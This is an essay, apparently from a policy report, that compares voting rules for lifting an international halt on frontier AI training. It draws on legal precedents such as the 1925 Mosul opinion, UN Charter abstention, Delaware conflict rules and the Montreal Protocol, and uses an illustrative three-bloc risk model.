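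The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons in 1651 why no one should judge their own case. People tend to act for their own benefit, so they will often judge wrongly. And even someone who could judge fairly has no better claim to do so than the other side. The second reason applies to honest governments too. If the United States may decide for itself that its training is safe, China can claim the same right.

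Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, describes how lawyers stretched the principle that no one should judge their own case. It first covered judges who were parties to a lawsuit, then judges with money at stake, and then judges who merely appeared to have an interest. Lawyers also stretched it from courts to legislatures and officials. Applying it to governments that vote in an international body goes further, because most of those bodies don't claim to be courts.

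### The Mosul opinion of 1925

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, applied the principle to Britain and Turkey in their dispute over the province of Mosul. Britain governed Iraq after the First World War and wanted it to include Mosul, while Turkey wanted the province back. The Treaty of Lausanne of 1923 gave the two governments nine months to agree on a frontier. If they failed, the dispute would go to the Council of the League of Nations.

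They did fail, and in September 1924 both promised the Council they would accept its decision. A year later they disagreed about what they had promised. Britain expected the Council to rule as an arbitrator, but Turkey argued that no solution could bind it without its consent. The Council asked the Court whether the Council's decision would be binding, whether it had to be unanimous, and whether Britain and Turkey could vote.

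The Court answered in November 1925 that the decision would bind both governments and that the Council had to be unanimous. Britain and Turkey could join the debate and vote, but their votes would not count towards unanimity. The League's founding treaty already left out the parties' votes in several procedures. Counting them here would also have given each government a veto over a settlement meant to end their dispute, and the Court added that no one can be judge in their own suit.

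Turkey then objected that the Council could adopt this opinion only by a unanimous vote that included Turkey. The Council overruled the objection and adopted the opinion without counting either party's vote. The Spectator (1925) reported that the British representative did not vote, while the Turkish one made a show of voting and the Council ignored it. Eight days later the Council fixed the frontier along a provisional line from the year before, which left Mosul in Iraq. Turkey accepted the frontier in a treaty in June 1926.

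The legal scholar Valentin Jeutner argues in *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019) that the Court was wrong to apply the principle to the Council, because it protects the impartiality of judges and the Council's members were politicians settling a political dispute. If the principle applied to politics, no government could vote on a measure that affected it. Jeutner also blames the opinion for Turkey's withdrawal from the proceedings and for a delay of almost ten years in its efforts to join the League. The Council did not follow the Court's reasoning after Japan invaded China in 1931.

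In the same opinion, the Court found it hard to imagine the Council adopting resolutions on world peace against the will of the members that would bear most of the consequences. The Court was thinking of powerful states, and a supporter of compute-weighted votes could quote the remark. But most of the deaths in a global AI catastrophe would be in countries with few chips, so the remark is at least as good an argument for giving those countries a vote.

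Two features of the case would be useful in a halt agreement. Both governments had accepted the Council's decision in advance, and states could do the same when they sign a halt. The Court also did not count the vote of either rival. In a vote on AI, excluding only the American or only the Chinese vote would strengthen the other country. Even if both were excluded, many of the remaining voters would depend on the United States or China for chips, trade or defence.

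### The abstention rule in the UN Charter

Article 27(3) of the 1945 UN Charter contains a version of the principle. It gives the five permanent members of the Security Council their veto, but adds that in some decisions "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" (quoted in The Procedure of the UN Security Council).

Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) sets out when a Council member must abstain. The member must be a party to a dispute, and the vote must concern substance, not procedure. The vote must also fall under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under a related provision on regional arrangements. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, so a permanent member can lawfully veto those measures against itself.

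Only six members have abstained while accepting, openly or implicitly, that the rule applied to them: Britain, France, Egypt, India, Pakistan and Argentina. India and Pakistan were the most consistent. In the early 1950s, each abstained from every relevant vote on their dispute while it sat on the Council. Argentina was the last to abstain, in June 1960, when the Council considered how the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann had been taken from Argentine territory to Israel.

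Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) cites one scholar's count of 16 failures to comply with the abstention rule between 1952 and 1990. In 1980, Britain did not take part in a vote on Southern Rhodesia, which it was then responsible for governing, but it did not mention the rule.

The best-known recent case is Russia's veto in March 2014 of a draft resolution that would have declared the referendum in Crimea invalid. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, point out that the draft also urged the parties to settle their dispute through dialogue, which placed it under Chapter VI. Yet no Council member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have been protecting their own right to vote in future disputes.

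Support for the rule has since grown, mostly outside the Council. In the Pact for the Future in September 2024, world leaders called for compliance with it. At a debate in November 2025, nine speakers from states outside the Council did the same, but no Council member did. Akira Kato concludes in an abstract in International Law Reporter (2025) that members are still legally bound by the rule despite decades of disuse.

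Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) finds the disuse of the abstention rule puzzling. Under Chapter VI the Council can do little more than urge the parties to negotiate, so a party would seem to lose almost nothing by abstaining. If governments won't abstain when so little is at stake, it would be naive to expect the United States to abstain from a vote on its most valuable industry merely because a treaty requires it.

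The wording of a treaty could help, however. The Charter requires the interested state to abstain, and if it doesn't, in practice someone else has to raise the matter before the vote. In the Mosul case Turkey voted, but the League Council didn't count its vote. A halt agreement could likewise require whoever counts the votes to exclude those of certain states. It would also need a clear test for which states to exclude. Security Council members have argued for decades about what makes a state a "party" and whether a "dispute" differs from a "situation", and "a stake in AI" is vaguer than any of those terms.

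### Is a vote to resume more like a verdict or a law?

Governments normally vote on general rules in which they have an interest. Japan voted on whaling and the European Union on tuna, and the rules did not require either to abstain. People expect this of lawmakers, since a parliament that excluded taxpayers could never pass a budget. Judges are different because they apply an existing standard to particular people and should reach the same answer whoever benefits.

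James Madison, one of the main framers of the US Constitution, thought lawmaking was closer to judging than it looks. He argued that many laws are judgments about the rights of large groups, and that the legislators who pass them are often parties to the cases they decide. His remedy was to set interested groups and institutions against one another. Vermeule doubts that such rivalry reliably produces good decisions. It might also fail to do so in a vote on resuming AI training, because the United States and China could both prefer to race.

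States voting on whether to resume training must estimate the probability of catastrophe and decide what probability is acceptable. The first task resembles judging, and the second resembles lawmaking. How much money an American company would make from a new model has no bearing on whether engineers can control it, so a stake gives the American government no special right to decide whether they can.

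The second task is a choice about values, and a state's gains and losses are part of what voters must weigh. Leaving out the United States would ignore about 4 per cent of the world's people and any benefit they would get. But a stake in the result entitles a state only to a share in the decision. In the example with three blocs, State A would accept more than twice the risk that the world should, and calling the vote legislation does not narrow that gap.

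A single yes-or-no vote doesn't show whether a government thinks the risk is small or thinks a large risk is worth taking. An official who privately puts the risk at 10 per cent and considers it worth taking can announce that training is "safe enough". If the agreement set a limit on acceptable risk at signing, states would later vote only on whether the risk was within that limit, and the case for excluding interested states would be much stronger. Otherwise, the states without a stake could vote on what the evidence shows about the risk, and then all states could vote on whether to accept it. Both methods would still be open to bias, because a state that expected to gain would push for a high limit from the start, and a numerical limit is hard to apply when nobody can measure the risk.

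The case for abstention is strongest when a decision concerns one named state. If the United States asked for permission to do one supervised training run in Virginia, it would be an applicant, and the other members would be judging its application. A vote on whether a state has broken the halt also concerns one named state. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state can ask the Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, and there is a good argument that an accused state on the Council must abstain from that vote.

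### What impartiality would cost

Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, calls the principle that no one should judge their own cause a misleading half-truth. American legislators set their own pay and often draw their own electoral districts, while federal judges rule on cases about judges' salaries. Vermeule doesn't defend every such arrangement, but argues that pointing out a conflict of interest is never enough. We also have to ask whether the conflict is avoidable and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

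Excluding states with a stake in the result may leave the decision to people who know less, because those with a stake have the most reason to learn about it. Compute-rich states have the developers and the test results, and some of what an experienced engineer knows about a model would be hard to write down. But a state can share its knowledge without having a vote, as Britain and Turkey could when they took part in the Council's debate over Mosul. Losing its vote might make a government more open, because it would have to persuade others with evidence.

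Another drawback of excluding interested states is the loss of their motivation, which Vermeule discusses under the old name of "energy". A self-interested official may do something useful that a neutral one would neglect. A compute-rich state that wants to resume has a reason to pay for safety research, propose tests and demand a decision. States with little to gain may be content to let the halt continue, as the whaling commission has done with its ban. This is a serious objection to excluding compute-rich states from drafting proposals or calling votes, but a weaker reason to count their votes, since they would still have a motive to argue for resuming without one.

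Vermeule also warns that whoever decides for an institution may end up controlling it. At the 1787 Constitutional Convention, delegates worried about members of Congress paying themselves, but many worried more about letting the states pay them. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Governments with the sole right to decide when American companies could train again would have similar leverage over the United States, and they could use it to obtain concessions unrelated to safety.

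Neutral judges can also be expensive. Vermeule gives the example of local tennis tournaments, where players call their own shots in the early rounds because referees cost too much, and referees are hired for the final rounds. Players have some reason to be fair because an opponent can retaliate, but that reason weakens near the end of a match. By the same logic, states might tolerate some self-judging in routine decisions under a halt, such as small adjustments to inspections, and insist on impartiality for the vote that could end it.

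Vermeule advises choosing the best set of precautions overall rather than the one that minimises self-dealing. A body can let a member with a stake vote but raise the number of votes required, as the US Constitutional Convention did when it required two-thirds of a chamber of Congress to expel a member.

The examples come mostly from American public law, though, where later elections, courts or legislatures can often correct a bad decision. One delegate, James Wilson, was willing to let presidents pardon traitors because Congress could still impeach a president who was party to the treason, which limited the possible damage. The damage from resuming AI training too early might have no such limit. Vermeule's own method, which weighs how likely self-dealing is against how much harm it could do, therefore favours much stronger precautions for AI than for legislators' pay.

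### The company-law remedy

Simple abstention works badly when one state has most of the votes. On Epoch AI's figures by location, the other states would have 28 per cent of all votes if the United States abstained. If the quota were a share of all votes, they could not reach even half, so an American abstention would have the same effect as a no. If the quota were two-thirds of the votes cast, China's 10 per cent of all votes would become 36 per cent of those cast (10/28), enough to block the proposal alone.

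Company law takes a different approach when a controlling shareholder wants to do business with the company. Suppose someone owns 72 per cent of a company and wants it to buy their factory. They could approve the purchase at any price, and the other shareholders would bear part of the cost. The usual remedy is to let the controlling shareholder vote but also require separate approval from the others.

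Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, rewrote its rules on conflicts of interest in March 2025. Under the new law, a controlling shareholder includes anyone with a majority of the voting power, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)* (2025). Willkie's *Delaware Passes Major Amendment to Its Leading General Corporation Law* (2025) explains that a deal can be protected from legal challenge by the approval of disinterested directors, or by a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders in an informed and uncoerced vote. A deal that takes the company private needs both for this protection.

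Under the rule, resuming training after a halt would require both the ordinary vote and a majority among states without a special stake. The United States could still block a resumption it thought dangerous, but it could no longer approve one alone. The argument from caution can support only that veto. Taking a company private permanently ends the other shareholders' ownership, so it is the closest parallel to a decision that states might never reverse. Following that model would mean seeking approval from independent experts as well as from disinterested states.

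Counting the second vote in chips creates a difficulty. If only the United States were left out for having a special stake, a majority would require just over 14 per cent of the world's compute, and China alone has 10 per cent. If China were also left out, states with just over 9 per cent could approve a resumption. Countries with no chips would have no influence in either case, and the second vote would protect them only if it counted countries or people instead.

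The conditions on the vote would also be harder to meet between states. An informed vote requires the compute-rich state to disclose its evidence, including results it would rather keep from a rival. An uncoerced vote would rule out threats to cut off chip exports to governments that vote no. It is less clear whether a state may warn that it will leave the agreement if it loses, since most treaties allow withdrawal. Delaware also lets a deal without disinterested approval stand if it is fair to the company and its shareholders. A court can judge fairness afterwards and award damages, but no court could do so after an AI catastrophe.

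### If every state has a stake

The strongest objection to all these rules is that nobody is disinterested. Every country could gain from better medicine or lose its citizens in a catastrophe, so a strict abstention rule would leave no voters. Courts have faced this problem when judges' own salaries were in dispute. Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity* that a judge may hear a case if virtually every other available judge has the same disqualifying interest and nobody could otherwise hear it. A compute-rich state could argue that the same reasoning lets every state vote.

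Vermeule questions whether the rule is necessary, because a court could decline to hear such a case. But if no state may vote on a halt, the halt could last longer than needed under MIRI's draft, or end too early under Finke's, which expires unless the parties extend it.

A better reply is that states' interests differ. The same objection arises in company law, since every shareholder gains or loses with the company. Under Delaware law, the test is whether someone would get a benefit that shareholders don't receive in common. By that test, a cure for cancer that every country could use would disqualify no state. A state would have a special interest if it owned most of the chips that a resumption would make more valuable, or if it had a good chance of winning a race for military superiority.

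A state with a small stake can still be biased. In the three-bloc example, State B's ratio of loss to gain is close to the world's, so it would judge the trade-off almost exactly as the world should, despite its ambitions. State A's ratio and the other states' ratio each differ from the world's by a factor of about two and a half, in opposite directions. Excluding State A would remove the bias towards resuming but leave the bias towards delay, which may be acceptable while delay is the easier mistake to repair.

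Nobody could calculate those ratios for real countries, so an agreement would need a cruder test, such as a limit on a state's share of the world's compute. The United States would exceed a limit of 10 per cent on every available count. China would be almost exactly at the limit if compute were counted by location, and well below it if compute were counted by ownership. States that profit from selling chips or chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, could have a large stake and still fall below the limit. Negotiators could name such states in the treaty and review the list at fixed intervals, so that nobody had to decide on the eve of a vote which states were disinterested.

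## Which voting rules limit the conflict of interest, and what does each cost?

A voting rule limits the conflict of interest if it stops a state from ending the halt when the risk is acceptable to that state but not to the world as a whole. Most such rules have a drawback, because they may prolong the halt after training has become safe enough or give compute-rich states less reason to join.

### What happens when governments disagree

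The default outcome when states can't agree matters at least as much as the number of votes a proposal needs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a deadlock keeps the halt in place. Under Finke's five-year agreement, a deadlock ends the halt, so a government that wants to resume training may only have to refuse an extension.

In the three-bloc example, State A has 75 per cent of the votes and is the only bloc that wants to resume at a risk of 15 per cent. If lifting the halt takes 85 per cent of the votes, State A falls short and the halt continues. But the halt ends if 85 per cent is needed to extend it, because the other blocs have only 25 per cent.

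The Antarctic krill fishery has had both kinds of default at once. The governments that manage it had a standing limit of 620,000 tonnes a season and a separate, renewable measure that spread the catch across areas. They failed to renew that measure in 2024, and a proposed replacement didn't win consensus the next year, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). The standing limit stayed in force. Associated Press' *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure* reports that the fleet reached it for the first time in the 2024–25 season and had to stop early. The fleet did so again on 12 August 2026, according to Fish Focus' *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year* (2026).

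The krill limit also came with a condition for relaxing it. According to CCAMLR (2025), the commission that runs the fishery, governments set a limit of 1.5 million tonnes in 1991 but agreed that they would need catch limits for smaller areas if the total exceeded 620,000 tonnes. The 620,000-tonne figure still applied in 2026.

A fixed end date creates other problems. Finke expects lobbyists to time their efforts to it, and developers confident that the halt will end could spend its last months preparing for a large training run. Extensions can also come very late. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, one month before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

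Compute-rich states might still insist on a fixed term, because it guarantees them a decision. A fixed term would be much safer if a minority could extend the halt. Suppose the halt in the example ended every two years unless states with at least a quarter of the votes asked to continue it. State B and the other states together have exactly a quarter, so they could extend the halt when the risk is 15 per cent. This rule has the same effect as requiring more than three-quarters of the votes to lift a permanent halt. None of the published drafts contains it.

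Even a permanent limit can loosen without a vote. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that better training methods will make any fixed threshold outdated. Restrictions on research would slow this, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto a lasting cut in the limit. One fix, which their draft doesn't include, would be to lower the limit every year unless the Council voted to keep it.

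### The three blocs under different rules

The table applies several rules to the three-bloc example. If training resumed, the world would lose 61.3 units at a risk of 15 per cent and 4.3 units at 9.7 per cent, but gain 24.8 units at 7 per cent. The last column shows the world's average result, counting a continued halt as zero, if the risk on the day of the vote is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 20 per cent.

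| Rule | Training resumes if the risk is below | At 15% | At 9.7% | At 7% | World's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of compute-weighted votes | 20% | Resumes | Resumes | Resumes | −7.5 |
| 85% of compute-weighted votes, or consensus between A and B | 10% | Halted | Resumes | Resumes | +23.1 |
| State A abstains, more than half of the remaining votes | 10% | Halted | Resumes | Resumes | +23.1 |
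| All three blocs must agree | 4% | Halted | Halted | Halted | +15.7 |
| Halt expires unless 85% vote to extend it | 20% | Resumes | Resumes | Resumes | −7.5 |
| Perfect rule | 9.3% | Halted | Halted | Resumes | +23.3 |

If votes are weighted by compute, a simple majority rule would leave the world worse off on average than a permanent ban on resuming. An 85 per cent quota does almost as well as a perfect rule, because State A then needs another state's support. The quota still makes small mistakes. For example, at 9.7 per cent, State A expects to gain 30.9 units and State B 0.45, so they agree to resume even though the other states lose 35.6.

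Requiring everyone's agreement prevents these mistakes but also blocks resumptions that would help the world. At 7 per cent, the other states would lose 18.8 units and would refuse. The table overstates the loss from refusing, because in practice governments could vote again once the risk had fallen.

The 85 per cent quota does so well only because State B's ratio of loss to gain is close to the world's. If State B's gain doubled from 15 to 30, perhaps because it now expected to win a race, its risk threshold would rise to 18.2 per cent, while the world's would rise only to 10.6 per cent. At a risk of 15 per cent, both rivals would vote yes and the world would lose 48.5 units. Requiring consensus between the United States and China would therefore protect the world well only if at least one of them was cautious rather than eager to race.

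A powerful government may accept consensus more readily than most other limits on its power, because it would get the same veto over a rival that the rival gets over it. In Forethought's informal survey of international organisations, unanimity was associated with high compliance and weighted voting with lower compliance. This is evidence against using weighted votes to keep states in an agreement, although weighting does make powerful states more willing to join.

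### A safety finding before the vote

When governments sign the agreement, they could set a ceiling on acceptable risk and allow a vote on resuming training only if an independent body estimates that the risk is below it. They would set the ceiling years before the vote, when they knew less about who would gain from resuming. An estimate below the ceiling would not oblige any government to vote yes.

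Several proposals contain parts of this idea. Scholefield and colleagues propose that governments would have to pause development of any model that national AI safety institutes judged to pose an unacceptable risk. They mention a precedent from nuclear power, where the American regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests limiting the existential risk from each leading company to 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

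Gan calculates that a constant risk at that monthly limit of 1 per cent adds up to about 11 per cent over a year, which is above the world's threshold in the three-bloc example. If five companies each ran that risk independently, the total for the year would be 45 per cent. A ceiling for a vote on resumption should therefore cover the total risk from everyone who would be free to train.

In the example, a 5 per cent ceiling on risk would make even a simple majority of compute fairly safe. State A could resume training only below that level, and the world's average result would rise from −7.5 to +18.3. The ceiling also leaves room for error, because assessors could estimate the risk at little more than half its true level without training resuming too early.

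But compute-rich states might capture the assessors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body for a four-year term, which it can renew once, and can dismiss the head at any time. Council members also pay the body's regular budget. If the United States and China both wanted to resume training, they could replace a head who disagreed. Capture would be harder if the head served a single long term, members paid the budget in advance, and states with few chips made some of the appointments.

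Honest assessors would still have trouble measuring the risk. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found methods within five days that worked on all ten. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has acknowledged that present evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. The burden of proof would therefore often decide the result. Doubt would extend the halt if the body had to find training safe before a vote could happen, but it would help the states that wanted to resume if a vote could go ahead unless the body found training dangerous.

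Governments could also accept the assessors' estimate but disagree about what it means. Finke expects them to weigh dangers such as mass unemployment and rogue AI differently, and some may be more cautious overall than the assessors. This is a reason to keep a vote after the finding. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments also make the decisions, but they start from scientific assessments. *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* records one change to the treaty's controls that they made this way. Proposals for such changes must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting, according to a text of the treaty from METI, Japan's industry ministry. Six months' notice before a vote on AI would give foreign experts time to check the evidence.

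Compute-rich states may resent a foreign body's power to prevent a vote, but they would accept it more easily than a rival's veto, because better evidence could change the body's finding and the body would have nothing to gain from holding them back.

### Chips that can block but not lift

Compute could count towards blocking a resumption but not towards approving one. States with, say, more than a quarter of the world's compute could keep the halt in place, but lifting it would take a majority of governments, each with one vote. This would preserve the veto that the argument from caution supports, without giving anyone the right to resume alone.

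No published draft of a halt uses this rule, but the Montreal Protocol originally had a similar one. According to EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, each country had to cut production of certain chemicals to half its 1986 level unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A country with more than a third of consumption could therefore stop the others from cancelling the cut, but it couldn't cancel the cut alone.

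In the three-bloc example, State A's veto would never change the outcome, because State A is always the keenest to resume. If most governments were in the group of other states, training would resume only below 4 per cent. The veto would be more useful if the leading state wanted to keep the pause to preserve its lead while its rivals wanted to resume.

This also weakens the rule as an incentive to join, because the rule doesn't address the American worry that the halt might never end. An American government would probably also ask for something like a guaranteed date for each vote.

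### Consent from states with few chips

A more direct remedy is to require two majorities, one among compute-rich states and one among the rest. The parties to the Montreal Protocol moved in this direction. Tightening the controls originally required the support of countries with at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. The London Amendment of 1990, as published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, replaced that requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties.

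States with few chips could withhold consent to get payment, or because they gain little from resuming. Some existing organisations have rules that limit such hold-outs. In the Council of the European Union, according to Forethought, a European Commission proposal normally needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking it on population grounds takes at least four members, so the three largest can't do so alone.

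Intelsat used a deadline to limit hold-outs. If a decision on the budget, contracts or launches was still stuck after 60 days, the extra votes that the United States needed from its partners fell from 12.5 per cent to 8.5 per cent, which it could reach without any European votes. If the quota for resuming AI training also fell with time, a compute-rich state would gain by waiting out its opponents. It would be safer to lower the quota only after the independent assessors had repeated a favourable finding.

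Recusal also gives the decision to other states, but it takes away the compute-rich state's veto. In the example, State B would have 60 per cent of the remaining votes and could decide alone. In practice, China might decide when American companies could train, and the United States seems very unlikely to sign such an agreement.

States could also take part in debates without having a vote. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council invite other parties to its debates and share sensitive information with them. The United States and China would give up very little under this arrangement, but they would choose whom to invite, and the invited parties couldn't stop them from resuming training.

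### Sharing the gains

Sharing the benefits of AI is the only one of these remedies that reduces the conflict itself. The others leave State A's interests unchanged and restrict how it can act on them. If State A had to give part of its gain to the other states, it would accept less risk and they would accept more. The world's threshold would stay at 9.3 per cent, because the total gain would be the same.

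| Units State A gives the other states if training goes well | State A's threshold | Other states' threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 18.4% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| 35 | 9.4% | 9.1% |

If State A gave away 35 of its 60 units, all three blocs would want nearly what was best for the world, and the voting rule would hardly matter. Giving away a tenth of its gain would change very little. In Forethought's proposal for an international AI project, countries that agree not to train frontier models would share 10 per cent of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. They would also get cheap access to the AI and promises that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. On these numbers, a package of that size might persuade countries to cooperate, but it wouldn't make their interests match those of the United States.

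Sharing works especially well with a consent rule. At a risk of 7 per cent, the other states expect to lose 18.8 units by resuming. State A could promise them just over 20 units if training went well, which would cover their expected loss and still leave State A better off. At 9.7 per cent, States A and B together expect to gain only 31.4 units while the other states expect to lose 35.6, so no promise could satisfy everyone. If every bloc had to agree and could bargain freely, training would resume only when the expected gain for all states combined was positive.

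State A might try to pay only the governments whose votes it needed. If the other states are all alike and half of them can consent for the whole group, States A and B could afford to buy that half's agreement at any risk below 11.5 per cent. That would allow some premature resumptions, though far fewer than a rule requiring a simple majority of compute. Payments could also enrich officials while their citizens bore the danger, so dividing part of the money by population would help.

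The bigger problem is that others might not believe the promise. A state that had won a decisive military advantage would have little reason to keep paying, and it can't share superiority over its rivals the way it can share money. Handing over equity or chips before training restarted would be more convincing. Forethought also proposes encrypting the model's weights and giving each founding member a part of them, if technically possible, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of those members to agree.

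American resistance is likely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists joint decision-making and benefit-sharing among the disadvantages of an allied project for the US government. Other states may even have to offer the leader concessions to bring it into an agreement. In the game-theoretic model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), joining can still make sense for a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, depending on how much it values victory and fears catastrophe. If it would rather stay out, the weaker state can offer it concessions. Negotiators might therefore have to give the United States something for accepting the halt, such as trade terms, and also get it to promise a share of the gains from resuming training.

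### Liability and deposits

Making a state pay for the harm it causes should have much the same effect as making it share its gains. If State A owed the other states 345 units after a catastrophe, its total loss would rise to 585 and its threshold would fall to 9.3 per cent, the same as the world's. The other states' threshold would rise to 8.9 per cent, because they could expect compensation.

However, State A would owe this money just after losing 240 units in a disaster. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they have too few assets to compensate their victims, and such a person has less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses a figure of about $20 billion for the damages from an AI accident that insurers could feasibly cover. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, that would compensate for 2,000 deaths. The nuclear industry has a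 similar gap. American law has limited its liability for accidents since 1957, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that the damage from an accident can still exceed that limit.

Money set aside in advance would solve part of this problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up the full amount beforehand and lose it if a specified disaster happens. It also discusses spreading unpaid liability across the AI industry. Some people hope the price of these bonds would reveal what investors know about the risk, and for a large cyberattack it could. After extinction, nobody would be left to collect the money, and the price wouldn't reflect that risk because investors who expected to die wouldn't care about losing the bond as well.

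Deposits would be more useful for enforcing the terms of a restart. A compute-rich state could place money or chips under other countries' control and lose them if it exceeded the new limit or refused an inspection. The penalty would apply while there was still time to prevent a disaster. It would have to be large, since a government that expected to win a race for superintelligence would willingly give up a few billion dollars. A large deposit would discourage some states from joining, but it would cost an honest government fairly little if it were returned after several years of compliance.

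### Smaller steps

Governments could raise the training limit in small steps and test the new models before each further increase. Scher and colleagues' proposal already lets the technical body test models trained within the limits and use the results to propose new limits. The body could also order a pause if a run produced worrying behaviour. If each step tripled the limit, five votes would raise it from 10^24 FLOP to about 2.4 × 10^26.

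Compute-rich states should find this easier to accept than a long wait for one decisive vote, because they would get some of the benefits early. But Gan distinguishes the danger of using a powerful model, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is. Taking smaller steps over a longer period therefore reduces the total danger from training only if researchers use the extra time to improve safety. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that first devoted all its computing power to safety research, then followed the usual path of development, could reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, so they are better evidence for doing safety research first than for the size of the benefit.

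Voters might also approve each step because it looked tolerable by itself. Five steps with a 9 per cent risk each would all fall below the world's 9.3 per cent threshold, but their combined risk would be 38 per cent. The ceiling should therefore apply to the whole series, with each step using up part of it.

A step may be irreversible, because once a dangerous model exists, people can run it on much less hardware than they needed to train it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that containing such a model would mean finding and monitoring even small clusters of chips, which may be prohibitively difficult, and that it would be far easier never to train it. Gradual increases protect the world only if tests reveal a problem before anyone trains a model that others can't contain.

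### Remedies that work together

In the most promising combination, the halt continues by default and votes follow a fixed timetable. Independent assessors would first have to find that the total risk is below a ceiling agreed at signing. Governments could then approve one small increase if both a compute-weighted majority and a majority of states with few chips supported it. Before the vote, compute-rich states would promise a large share of the gains and leave a deposit that they would lose if they broke the new limit. No published proposal combines these rules this way, and the case for doing so rests partly on an example with invented numbers.

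Each part makes up for a weakness in another. States with few chips might block a safe resumption, but a share of the gains gives them a reason to agree. Without the consent rule, compute-rich states would have little reason to share those gains, since they could resume anyway. The safety finding protects everyone if rivals both want to race or if governments sell their votes. The timetable stops opponents from delaying a decision by keeping it off the agenda.

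Other combinations of rules work badly. A high quota does harm if the halt expires by default. Recusal adds little if states with few chips must already consent, and it makes the United States less likely to join. Liability can't replace a safety finding, because it is least effective in the worst catastrophes.

The United States might reject the full combination because it would lose the power to resume alone and would have to pay for other countries' consent. A simpler agreement would require only a favourable safety finding and consensus between the United States and China. Countries with few chips would have no vote, but the finding would guard against the main failure of a two-power consensus. If both rivals in the example want to race, they would agree to resume at any risk below 18.2 per cent, while a 5 per cent ceiling would make them wait. The simpler agreement seems the best fallback,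 provided that the two governments can't dismiss the assessors.

A compute-rich state that disliked the rules could still leave and form a new agreement on better terms. When some members of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the major trading powers withdrew and joined a new treaty that created the World Trade Organization. As Forethought recounts, the other members had to follow if they wanted to keep the benefits of trading with those powers. The United States and China could replace a halt agreement in the same way if both wanted to resume training.

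Other countries have some means of preventing a state from resuming training without the required votes. Forethought suggests that the states essential to making AI chips could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from an American project that excluded them. When they signed a halt, they could similarly promise to stop supplying any state that broke it. The threat would take time to work, because a state that left would keep the chips it already had. Finke mentions a faster check, in which each signatory would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop training by withholding it. Without something like that, Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.
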